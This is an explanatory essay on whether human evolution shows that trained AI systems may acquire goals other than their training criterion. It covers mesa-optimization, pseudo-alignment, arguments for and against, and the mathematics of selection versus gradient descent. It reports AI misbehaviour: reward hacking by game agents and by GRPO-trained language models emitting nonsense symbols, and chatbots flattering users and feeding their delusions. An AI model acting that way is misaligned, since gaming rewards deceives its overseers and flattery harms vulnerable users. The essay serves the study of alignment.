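# Evolution as an analogy for machine learning: what it shows about the goals of trained systems

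## The argument from evolution and its terms

The evolution analogy, a common argument in writing about artificial intelligence, compares the training of AI systems with human evolution. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. It shaped the human brain by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves. Yet few people set out to spread their genes. They want food, sex, love and status, and many use contraception. Some writers on AI infer that a system trained to score well on some measure may similarly end up wanting something other than a good score.

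The comparison with evolution is influential in the field because nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system into its code. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls such systems "grown rather than crafted" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview. He explains that programmers write the procedure that shapes the system and then see what it produces. If the system does something they dislike, they can't fix it by deleting a line of code. If goals arise as by-products of a search that nobody fully understands, then evolution looks like relevant evidence, because it is the only search known to have produced human minds. People disagree about what it is evidence for, and much of the disagreement depends on details of biology and machine learning that the short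 version of the argument leaves out.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Organisms of one species differ from each other, and they pass some of these differences to their offspring through their genes. When some variants leave more offspring than others, the genes behind the successful variants tend to become more common. Nobody chooses these genes, and the process involves no foresight. Biologists call an organism's success in leaving offspring its fitness.

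Counting an organism's own offspring misses something, though, because its relatives carry copies of the same genes. A gene that leads a bird to feed its sister's chicks can spread even if the helper raises fewer chicks of its own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Selection favours an act of help when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. The factor r is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same copy of a gene because the two share an ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an animal loses one offspring by helping, and the recipient raises three more. If the recipient is a full sister, rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so a gene for helping spreads. If she is a first cousin, rb is 0.375, and selection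 works against the gene. Selection would favor helping a first cousin only if b were more than eight.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Only the difference the organism itself makes counts, so a nephew who would have thrived without his aunt's help adds nothing to her inclusive fitness.

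An animal does not need to know any of this to behave as though it did. A reed warbler feeds the chicks that gape in its nest. These are usually its own, but if a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the warbler feeds the cuckoo chick.

### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, begins with the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the network must turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A loss function measures how far its answers are from the correct labels, and training means adjusting the parameters until the loss is low. Engineers keep some labelled pictures back for a test, since a network could memorise every training picture and still fail on a new one.

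Gradient descent is the usual method of adjustment. It repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the measured error:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (slope of the loss)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one parameter, w, whose loss is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. With η at 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6 and brings the loss down to 5.76. The second moves it to 1.08, and so on towards 3. A large language model undergoes the same treatment with billions of parameters at once. Its first training task is to predict the next fragment of a text, and for each batch of text the procedure computes how much better or worse the predictions would have been had each parameter been slightly different.

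Engineers use reinforcement learning for tasks that have no answer key. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward can come from a game's score or from people. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, says that for chatbots, people pick the better of two answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers use its predictions to reinforce the first model. Soares adds that in a newer kind of training, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning on, say, a mathematics problem, and engineers reinforce the chains that reach the right solution.

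### Criterion, goals and proxies

Four terms distinguish things that people often conflate when they talk about "what the AI was trained to do." A thought experiment illustrates the differences. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects, and either outcome is consistent with the training rewards.

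The *training criterion* is whatever the training process scores, here the reward for reaching a door. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, which the criterion may capture badly. For example, they may have wanted an agent that leaves the building but rewarded reaching doors because that was easier to score. The *learned goal* is what the trained system pursues, as shown by how it acts when circumstances change. If an agent walks past a blue door to a red box, its learned goal is redness. Redness is then a *proxy*, something that correlated with the criterion during training and that the system now pursues for its own sake.

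| | In human evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting process | Natural selection | Gradient descent, often driven by rewards |
| What it changes | Genes | The network's parameters |
| Training criterion | Inclusive genetic fitness | Loss or reward |
| Intended goal | None, since nobody designed humans | What the designers want |
| Learned goal | Food, sex, love, status and more | Often unknown |
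| Example of a proxy | Sweetness, for nutrition | A user's approval, for the user's good |
| Conditions of selection | The ancestral environment | The training distribution |

The last row matters because proxies can usually be detected only under a distribution shift, that is, when a system acts in conditions unlike those of its training.

An AI project can go wrong because the criterion does not match the intended goal, or because the learned goal does not match the criterion. Greenberg mentions game-playing programs that go round in circles to exploit a glitch that yields points. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the criterion in ways the designers did not intend, and the fault may lie wholly in the choice of criterion. Evolution has no entry for an intended goal because it had no designer, so the human case bears directly only on the gap between criterion and learned goal.

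Some real cases are hard to classify, and Soares himself calls the line blurry. When a chatbot flatters a user who is losing touch with reality, it may be doing exactly what users' ratings rewarded, or it may have learned a drive to flatter that goes beyond anything the ratings rewarded.

### The argument in premises

Different writers put the argument differently. A fairly full version runs:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
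2. The humans who resulted pursue other things, which went along with fitness in the ancestral environment.
3. As humans gained knowledge and changed their surroundings, they came to pursue those things in ways that do little for fitness or harm it.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
5. Advanced AI systems will have abilities, and meet conditions, that their training did not cover.
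6. So such systems will pursue things other than their training criterion, and the difference will show once they are capable enough.

Critics object to nearly every line of the argument. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a hostile essay, reduces it to three lines: evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. The essay first objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, though it grants that the argument can be restated without giving evolution goals. The short version also shows why the argument needs its fourth premise, since without it we could not infer anything about networks from a fact about humans.

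The facts about diet and birth rates behind premises 2 and 3 are more mixed than the slogan suggests. The argument depends most on premise 4, and even the argument's best-known defenders are careful about it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, describe both evolution and training as blindly adjusting inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. They also list large differences between the two and advise readers to use biological analogies with care.

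### How strong a conclusion?

The sixth line hides a choice among three claims, and people who disagree about "the evolution argument" are quite often disagreeing about different ones:

- A learned goal *can* differ from the training criterion.
- A learned goal usually *will* differ from it.
- Nobody can predict the difference or prevent it.

One sound example is enough to show that something can happen. If selection on one criterion really did produce human minds that pursue something else, then this is possible, and we would need a special reason to think gradient descent could not do the same.

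The claim that something "usually will" happen needs either a record of many cases, from which to estimate a rate, or an explanation of why selection tends to produce proxies and why that explanation also applies to networks. The human case alone provides neither. The claim that nobody can predict or prevent the difference needs still more support, because an informed observer might have been able to predict a departure from the criterion, or a designer with control over the training might have been able to prevent it.

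Stronger claims have larger practical consequences. Someone who accepts only the "can" claim has reason to test AI systems under unfamiliar conditions before relying on them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to the last claim, and they want the race to build superhuman AI to stop.

### Where the argument came from

The ideas behind this argument existed well before anyone applied them to AI. Richard Dawkins ended the main argument of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which made the gene's-eye view of evolution famous, by saying that humans, alone on earth, can rebel against their genes. In notes to a later edition, he gave contraception as an everyday example. The anthropologist Donald Symons disagreed with colleagues who tested evolutionary ideas by counting people's children. He argued that selection built psychological mechanisms that worked in past environments, so present-day reproductive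 success is a poor guide to what those mechanisms are for.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the idea its standard wording in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), where they described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce. They argued, in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. The wiki's own example is taste. If taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious.

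Yudkowsky brought the point into the discussion of AI. His *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes the line from Tooby and Cosmides as its motto and illustrates it with sugar and fat. These were once scarce and critical and are now cheap and often harmful, but human taste buds have not changed. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. In other posts from 2007 and 2008, he described human values as the many fragments left by selection on a single criterion, and warned against assuming that an AI would acquire the same ones.

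The paper by Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea a technical vocabulary that much later work uses. They distinguish what a system is *optimized* to do from what it *optimizes for*. An optimizer, in their sense, searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is a search through possible parameters. They call the training procedure the *base optimizer* and the criterion it uses to choose among systems the *base objective*. Sometimes the network it finds is also an optimizer, for instance because it plans. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion it uses to choose among its own outputs its *mesa-objective*.

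The base objective is the training criterion. "Mesa-objective" is a narrower term than "learned goal", because a network has a mesa-objective only if it actually searches by an internal standard. A system that runs on a collection of habits has none, though its behavior may still consistently favor one outcome. The paper uses a separate term, *behavioral objective*, for the goal an observer would infer from behavior alone. *Inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective. A system is *pseudo-aligned* if its base objective and mesa-objective agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, as with the agent that heads for red things.

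The paper uses evolution as an illustration. Most organisms, including plants, carry out heuristics that selection fixed in advance, whereas human brains also plan, and so produce behaviour that is new from the standpoint of the process that made them. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a later blog essay, gives an everyday example. Evolution instilled hunger, and the author worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Such planning serves the planner's own objective, which is how a person can decide to have no children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof, and say that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They use it to support the "can" conclusion and leave the question of how often this happens to the rest of the paper.

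By 2022 the claims had grown. In his list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky called inclusive reproductive fitness an "outer loss function" and said that humans had stopped being aligned with it well after the invention of farming, once their technology had advanced rapidly. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes the passage to dispute it. The same summer, Soares used human history as his main precedent to argue that an AI's abilities would carry over to new conditions while its good behaviour would not. He called the point at which this would happen a "sharp left turn". Pope answered in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the precedent depends on a peculiarity of human learning. The comparison was by now familiar enough that a dialogue about it was titled *The Standard Analogy*.

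Soares has since explained the step from "can" to "will" more clearly. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he asks the listener to imagine watching early humans with two theories in mind. One is that humans care about reproduction itself. The other is that they care about things that merely happen to lead to it, and will invent birth control when they can. Both theories predict that early humans reproduce well, and better as they grow cleverer, so watching them do it cannot show which theory is true. In the same way, he argues, the helpfulness of present chatbots is no evidence that they care about helping. This follows if both theories predict the observed behaviour equally well, but it only removes a reason for confidence that chatbots care. Showing that the second theory is true of AI requires cases where the two make different predictions, so Soares points to chatbots that feed a user's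 delusions even though the same chatbots, when asked, answer that they should not.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, brought the argument to a general audience and took it to its strongest conclusion. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, they describe human desires as "proxies of proxies": flavour went along with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction, until people could make whatever tasted best. Sucralose, a sweetener with no food value, is the purest case. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) draws the parallel that a powerful AI might pursue something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. It also reports their view that developers "will almost certainly fail" to instil drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training.

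Their main example of unpredictability is ice cream. In the version retold by Liu (2025) in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, they imagine aliens who have studied human evolution closely enough to know that people will crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens would still not have predicted ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description better. Liu made the dish and served it to about ten people at a writing residency. Of the six who filled in her survey, two liked it better than ice cream and one rated them equal. Liu records no score below 7. A survey of six volunteers at a tasting can't settle anything about human nature, but the result suggests that the aliens' guess would have been decent.

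How unpredictable the outcome looks therefore depends on how specific the prediction must be. The aliens get the broad category right but the particular dessert wrong. In a critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) takes the book to mean that one can predict little about what a mind will want in a new environment from knowing how it was selected or trained. The ice cream story is too weak to support such a general claim. The pressing question for AI is also a broad one, whether the things a system comes to want leave room for human beings, and failing to predict the exact dessert does not show that broad questions are hopeless.

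The written position on prevention is more limited than the slogan. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page on the book's site, says that getting AI systems to want the right things robustly does not seem impossible in theory. According to the page, researchers could be expected to find ways to make the problem more solvable if they had many decades and unlimited retries after failure, but they are nowhere near this now and will not get unlimited retries. That is a judgement about the state of engineering and the time available, and the history of the human sweet tooth has little bearing on either.

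## How natural selection and gradient descent make changes

The fourth premise of the argument is that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that gave humans goals other than fitness. Both processes have exact mathematical descriptions, so we can compare them one step at a time. The descriptions are closely alike in how a score improves. They determine much less about what sort of organism or network achieves the score, and the premise depends mainly on that.

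### One generation of selection

Selection works on existing variants, which come from mutation and, in sexual species, from the reshuffling of parents' genes. In each generation, the carriers of a variant leave some average number of offspring, which this section calls the variant's fitness, and the variant's share of the population shifts accordingly. Selection makes this change without computing a score or rewriting the genes of any living organism.

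Suppose half the microbes in a dish carry variant A and half carry variant B. Carriers of A leave 1.1 offspring on average and carriers of B leave 1.0, so the population average is 1.05. The share of A in the next generation is

0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05 = 0.524

Each further generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.1, and A passes 99 per cent in generation 49. A rare variant's share grows far more slowly at first. If only one microbe in a thousand carried A, its share would rise from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent in a generation, less than a two-hundredth of the gain it makes when it starts at 50 per cent.

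George Price, a self-taught geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that follows the average of a trait instead of the share of a variant:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The relative fitness w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with high values of z leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. This term covers changes in transmission, such as mutation.

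Suppose A cells are 12 micrometres long and B cells are 10. Their relative fitnesses are 1.048 and 0.952, and the covariance between length and fitness is 0.048. If daughter cells match their parents, average length rises from 11 to 11.048 micrometres. If daughters of both variants are 0.02 micrometres shorter than their parents, it rises by only 0.028. This calculation does not include the reason for A's success. The covariance would still be 0.048 if A's advantage came from a better enzyme and length had no effect on fitness.

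Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, handles many traits at once:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Now z̄ is the list of trait averages. W̄ is the mean fitness of the population, ln is the natural logarithm, and ∇ ln W̄ is the list of how fast ln W̄ rises as each trait's average increases. G is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure the heritable variation in each trait, and its other entries measure how strongly two traits vary together. The equation assumes that traits follow a bell curve and that an individual's fitness does not depend on how common its type is.

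Selection can change a trait that gives no benefit if the trait covaries in G with one that does. Suppose leg length and arm length each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and only longer legs improve fitness, with a slope of 0.1. Legs then lengthen by 0.1 and arms by 0.05. A trait with no heritable variation does not change, however much a change would help.

### One step of training

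Gradient descent works on a single network, and there need be no rival variants. The training program works backwards through the network to find the slope of the loss for each parameter, and then changes all the parameters at once. In notation like Lande's, the update is

Δθ = −η ∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of parameters, Δθ the change in them, ∇L(θ) the list of slopes of the loss L, and η the step size, as before.

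The gradient descent update looks a lot like Lande's equation. Both multiply a list of slopes by something that sets how far to move in each direction. In plain gradient descent, this is a single number that the engineers choose. In selection, it is G, which depends on the variation in the population. The two processes also differ in how much information each trial provides. A microbe's life yields one outcome for its whole genome, whereas a training step yields a separate slope for every parameter, and a large language model has billions of parameters.

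The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has built the resemblance into a general scheme. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits any update into four parts:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M rescales movement in each direction, as G does for traits. The bias b includes terms such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the present one, and ξ is random noise. Natural selection and gradient descent both fit this form, as does Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that gives each parameter its own step size. But Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change", not an empirical hypothesis. The law fits nearly every learning process, whether or not the process produces faithful systems, which limits how much it can support the evolution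 argument.

### The same choice made by a learner

For a simple choice, natural selection and gradient descent can match exactly. Suppose a program picks option A with probability p and option B otherwise, and receives a reward of 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B. Its expected reward is 1 + 0.1p, so it should raise p. The right step size is less obvious, because adding 0.01 to p barely changes the program's behaviour when p is 0.50 but makes option A eleven times as common when p is 0.001.

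The natural gradient, a method due to the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, allows for this. It measures the length of a step by how much the probabilities shift, using a quantity called Fisher information, which for a two-way choice is 1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing the slope by it gives

Δp = p(1 − p) × slope

At p = 0.5, the slope of the logarithm of expected reward is 0.1/1.05, or 0.0952. Using this slope gives a step of 0.25 × 0.0952 = 0.0238, which moves p to 0.524, the same as the microbes' new share. Lande's equation gives the same result because p(1 − p) is also the variance of a trait that equals 1 in carriers of A and 0 in all others.

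With any number of variants, biologists write the continuous version as the replicator equation:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where pᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. This is the natural gradient of average fitness when the fitnesses stay fixed.

Ordinary gradient descent would take a different step. A network typically stores parameters that produce a score, which it then converts into the probability p. If the score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a generation of selection adds 0.095 to it, however rare A is. An ordinary gradient step on expected reward adds η × 0.1 × p(1 − p), which is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. Both processes make A more common, but a good option that the learner rarely tries takes far longer to become common under ordinary gradient descent.

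### From small mutations to slopes

In these examples, selection chose among existing variants. Random mutation followed by selection can also follow a slope that nobody has calculated. Near any point, a smooth loss is approximately a tilted plane. If small mutations are equally likely in all directions, those that point downhill survive more often, and their sideways components cancel on average.

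Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed mutation and selection in a single network. Their procedure adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. It keeps the mutant if the loss does not rise, and with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, where a larger β means stricter selection. As the mutations shrink, the network's path becomes gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus noise. If the procedure never accepts a worse mutant, the path still follows the slope, but the average step size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

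Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 mutating runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent, and a deeper network with 7,489 parameters gave a similar result. Single runs could stray far from that path. In a test with looser selection, they looked little like it, and only their average agreed with it. This matters for the comparison with evolution because life on earth is a single run. The researchers also say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

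Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar result with models somewhat closer to biology. In the simplest, a parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and one of the two survives at random, with better odds for the fitter. When mutations are very small and equally likely in all directions, those that survive point, on average, exactly in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. He extended this to a population in which each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next arises, and then to a sexual population in which many mutations spread at once. All three models assume that the fitness of a given genome never changes. Sourbut stresses that real evolution breaks his assumptions. Predators, parasites and rivals evolve too, so he compares evolution as a whole to programs that train by playing against copies of themselves.

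Sourbut called his result an equivalence between selection and stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random batch of examples. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected to the word "equivalence". In real training the noise comes from the choice of examples, so if two parameters respond to the same feature of the examples, an unusual batch pushes both of them together. In Sourbut's model, mutations change the two independently. The model's implied step size also varies with the steepness of the slope, whereas plain gradient descent uses a fixed step size, η. Finally, nostalgebraist argued that a random search with tiny steps unsurprisingly follows the slope, because the slope is all it can detect, and that by this standard almost every optimiser would be equivalent to gradient descent.

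Sourbut conceded that he had not shown that the noise matches, but thought this a minor detail. He said engineers use many variants of gradient descent with different step sizes, and he doubted that the choice of variant affected the conclusions people wanted to draw. nostalgebraist replied that engineers keep inventing variants because the differences matter, and that Adam and plain gradient descent can reach solutions with different characteristics.

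Sourbut's result holds for the average direction of a step under his assumptions. But nostalgebraist has the stronger argument about goals, because whether a system learns to want doors or red things may depend on the kind of detail that the word "equivalence" leaves out.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Recent experiments make it possible to check how much such details matter in practice. Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of training methods that borrow mutation and selection from biology. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion of them. At each step their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds random noise to the parameters of each. It scores the copies on the task and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

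Δθ = α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙ εₙ

N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise in copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's reward, rescaled so that the average copy gets zero. Σ adds up the products over all the copies, and α sets the step size. This method still differs from natural selection because no individual copy survives.

The usual alternative to ES is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to a question from one model, compares their rewards, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and ES scored higher on all seven models. One model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.3 per cent of the puzzles after training with ES and 14.8 per cent after the best GRPO run. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead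 to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same model on the same puzzle and got 53.0 per cent with ES and 56.4 per cent with GRPO. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy. GRPO scored slightly higher on most of their other tests.

Even if both methods can reach similar scores, they may produce different models. To test this, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, once with each method. They then measured how far its parameters had moved and tested it on general knowledge and instruction following, which neither method had trained.

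| Measure | Before | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, trained on that task alone | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Distance moved by the parameters after the first task | 0 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Share of parameters almost unchanged after the first task | | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General knowledge after all four tasks | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions after all four tasks | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

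Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement as mostly a random walk. A model with billions of parameters has many directions in which small changes leave the reward the same. The reward doesn't correct movement in these directions, so the noise in ES's updates accumulates. Their theory puts the expected squared distance at α²Td/N, where T is the number of steps and d the number of parameters. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d about four billion), the distance should be about 87, almost exactly what they measured. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the predicted and measured distances were both 173. A similar process in biology is genetic drift, in which variants that don't affect fitness become more or less common by chance.

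The random walk also supports nostalgebraist's point about noise. Independent mutations move the parameters in directions that make no difference to any example, but batch noise does not, because it comes from the slopes of individual examples.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the drift does. Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained with ES kept losing accuracy on an older test of common sense after it had stopped improving at Countdown. Its accuracy ended about 10 per cent below its best, while the GRPO model's held steady. They attribute the loss to the size of the drift. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. In its experiments, a small set of the larger parameter changes accounted for the gains, and most of the other changes had little effect. Under suitable settings, the models largely kept their other abilities.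 Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets.

ES and GRPO also leave models with a different range of answers. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, even though GRPO gave the larger average gain on a single attempt. ES models did better than the untrained model on average, both on a single attempt and over many. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, with ES typically ahead from the second attempt. Hayes and several coauthors work at the lab that developed the ES method, but Ba and colleagues do not.

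The evidence on reward hacking is more limited. Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer concisely, rewarding it only for how closely its answer's length matched that of a short correct answer. Some GRPO models learned to output a few nonsensical symbols of about the right length. This happened when training included little or no penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, and stronger penalties prevented it. ES reached similar rewards without such a penalty and never hacked the reward. Qiu and colleagues, who developed the ES method, compared the two on only one task, with four runs per setting. They say that GRPO "sometimes" hacked the reward but give no rate.

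Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they write that the mechanisms behind the differences still need to be characterised. ES rewards many models with slightly different parameters, so a trick that works only at one precise setting scores badly on average. GRPO varies its answers word by word and can find by chance a single symbol that earns reward. If this is right, ES should protect only against fragile tricks. A way of cheating that survives small changes to the parameters would score well across these models, and ES would reinforce it.

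### Equal scores, different learners

A version of the maze example small enough to solve by hand shows why learners with equal scores can still differ in this way. A learner assigns each object a value of a × door + b × red, where "door" is 1 for doors and 0 otherwise, and "red" is 1 for red objects and 0 otherwise. Every object in training is a red door with a correct value of 3, so the loss is (a + b − 3)², which is zero for any weights a and b that add up to 3.

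Starting from zero, plain gradient descent moves a and b equally and stops at 1.5 each. The resulting learner values a blue door and a red box equally. If a takes steps four times as large as b, the learner ends with a = 2.4 and b = 0.6 and prefers the door. If the step sizes are swapped, it prefers the box. By Lande's equation, a population with four times as much heritable variation in one of the weights would be biased in the same way. An evolution strategy would add random drift along the line a + b = 3, so different runs could end with different preferences. All of these learners have a training loss at or near zero.

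Selection and gradient descent both keep what scored well, whatever produced the score, so neither inherently favors a learner that cares about the criterion over one that cares about something correlated with it. The mathematics therefore supports the fourth premise only as far as the claim that a learned goal *can* differ from the training criterion. It does not imply that it usually will. Which of the equally good solutions a process finds depends on where it starts, how it scales its steps, what noise it adds and, in biology, how much a small genome can specify. Networks and brains differ in all of these, and the experiments with ES show that changing the training method alone can change the result, though none of them tested what goals the models had learned.

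## Whether evolution has a goal that humans could miss

Engineers write down a loss or a reward before training starts, but nobody did this for natural selection. The argument's first premise, that selection shaped humans by the single criterion of inclusive genetic fitness, is therefore an interpretation, and some critics think it is mistaken. If evolution had no fixed criterion, humans can't have departed from it, and their taste for ice cream would tell us little about AI.

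### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, a writer, made this case in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023) with the example of a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Colour is largely determined by one gene, which has a light and a dark version, and every moth carries two copies of it. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps the moths that look light enough, which are all 36 of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each moth kept passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. A light copy therefore leaves 45 copies on average and a dark one 32.5, and these averages are the fitnesses of the two versions.

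Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder is optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the fitness values only measure how strongly the breeding favours them. Since the arithmetic is the same if birds select the moths, he concludes that natural selection also acts on particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this view some support. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness can measure the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

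The favoured traits also change. Most peppered moths in England were light until factory soot blackened the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, light moths became the majority again. Sotala's other example is a strain of bacteria that makes both a toxin and its antidote. The strain spreads by killing its competitors, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy and bacteria that stop making it do better. The antidote then becomes a waste too, and once most bacteria have lost it, a toxin-making strain can spread again.

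Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Suppose, in an example from Sotala with invented numbers added, that some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. A bush leaves 3 offspring among bushes and 1 among trees, while a tree leaves 4 among bushes and 2 among trees. A tree always leaves one more than a bush would in the same place, so trees take over. If x is the trees' share of the population, average fitness is 3 − x, so it falls from 3 to 2 as they spread. Lande's equation rules out such cases by assuming that selection raises average fitness. A theorem published by the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1930 seemed to imply that fitness steadily improves in general. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts how population geneticists later showed that average fitness can fall in cases like that of the trees, and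 also when reproduction reshuffles genes that work together.

One commenter on Sotala's essay replied that reinforcement learning has a shifting objective in the same sense. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, might earn rewards early on with a tactic that beats weak opponents. Once its opponents learn to defend, the tactic earns nothing. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that engineers reward for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing. The commenter still disagreed, because which positions win depends on the opponent, much as which ways of living succeed depends on the environment. Another commenter suggested that animals in a changing climate have always been selected for a single conditional trait: long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm.

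The commenters have the stronger argument. Selection can switch between favouring and disfavouring the toxin, but it never favours bacteria for leaving fewer descendants than their rivals, which would be the equivalent of rewarding AlphaGo for losing. The breeder could have chosen the moths' colour by tossing a coin, and that choice would have determined their fitness. In the sooty cities, by contrast, colour mattered only because it affected which moths survived to reproduce. "Leave more copies than the alternatives" is therefore a constant rule, though partly because it is so close to a definition of success, and Sotala is right that we can infer very little from it about what an organism will be like.

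Sotala draws an encouraging lesson for AI. Engineers who train a network to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout, so he expects the network to follow it more closely than humans follow fitness. But his moth example counts against this. In the breeder's cage, selection for lightness and selection for fitness are two descriptions of the same process. Similarly, in the maze where every door is red, keeping the reward constant doesn't distinguish seeking doors from seeking red things. In the comments, Sotala accepted that behaviour can persist after its consequences change, but he objected to the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI to end up unrecognisably far from its training.

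### Organisms as agents

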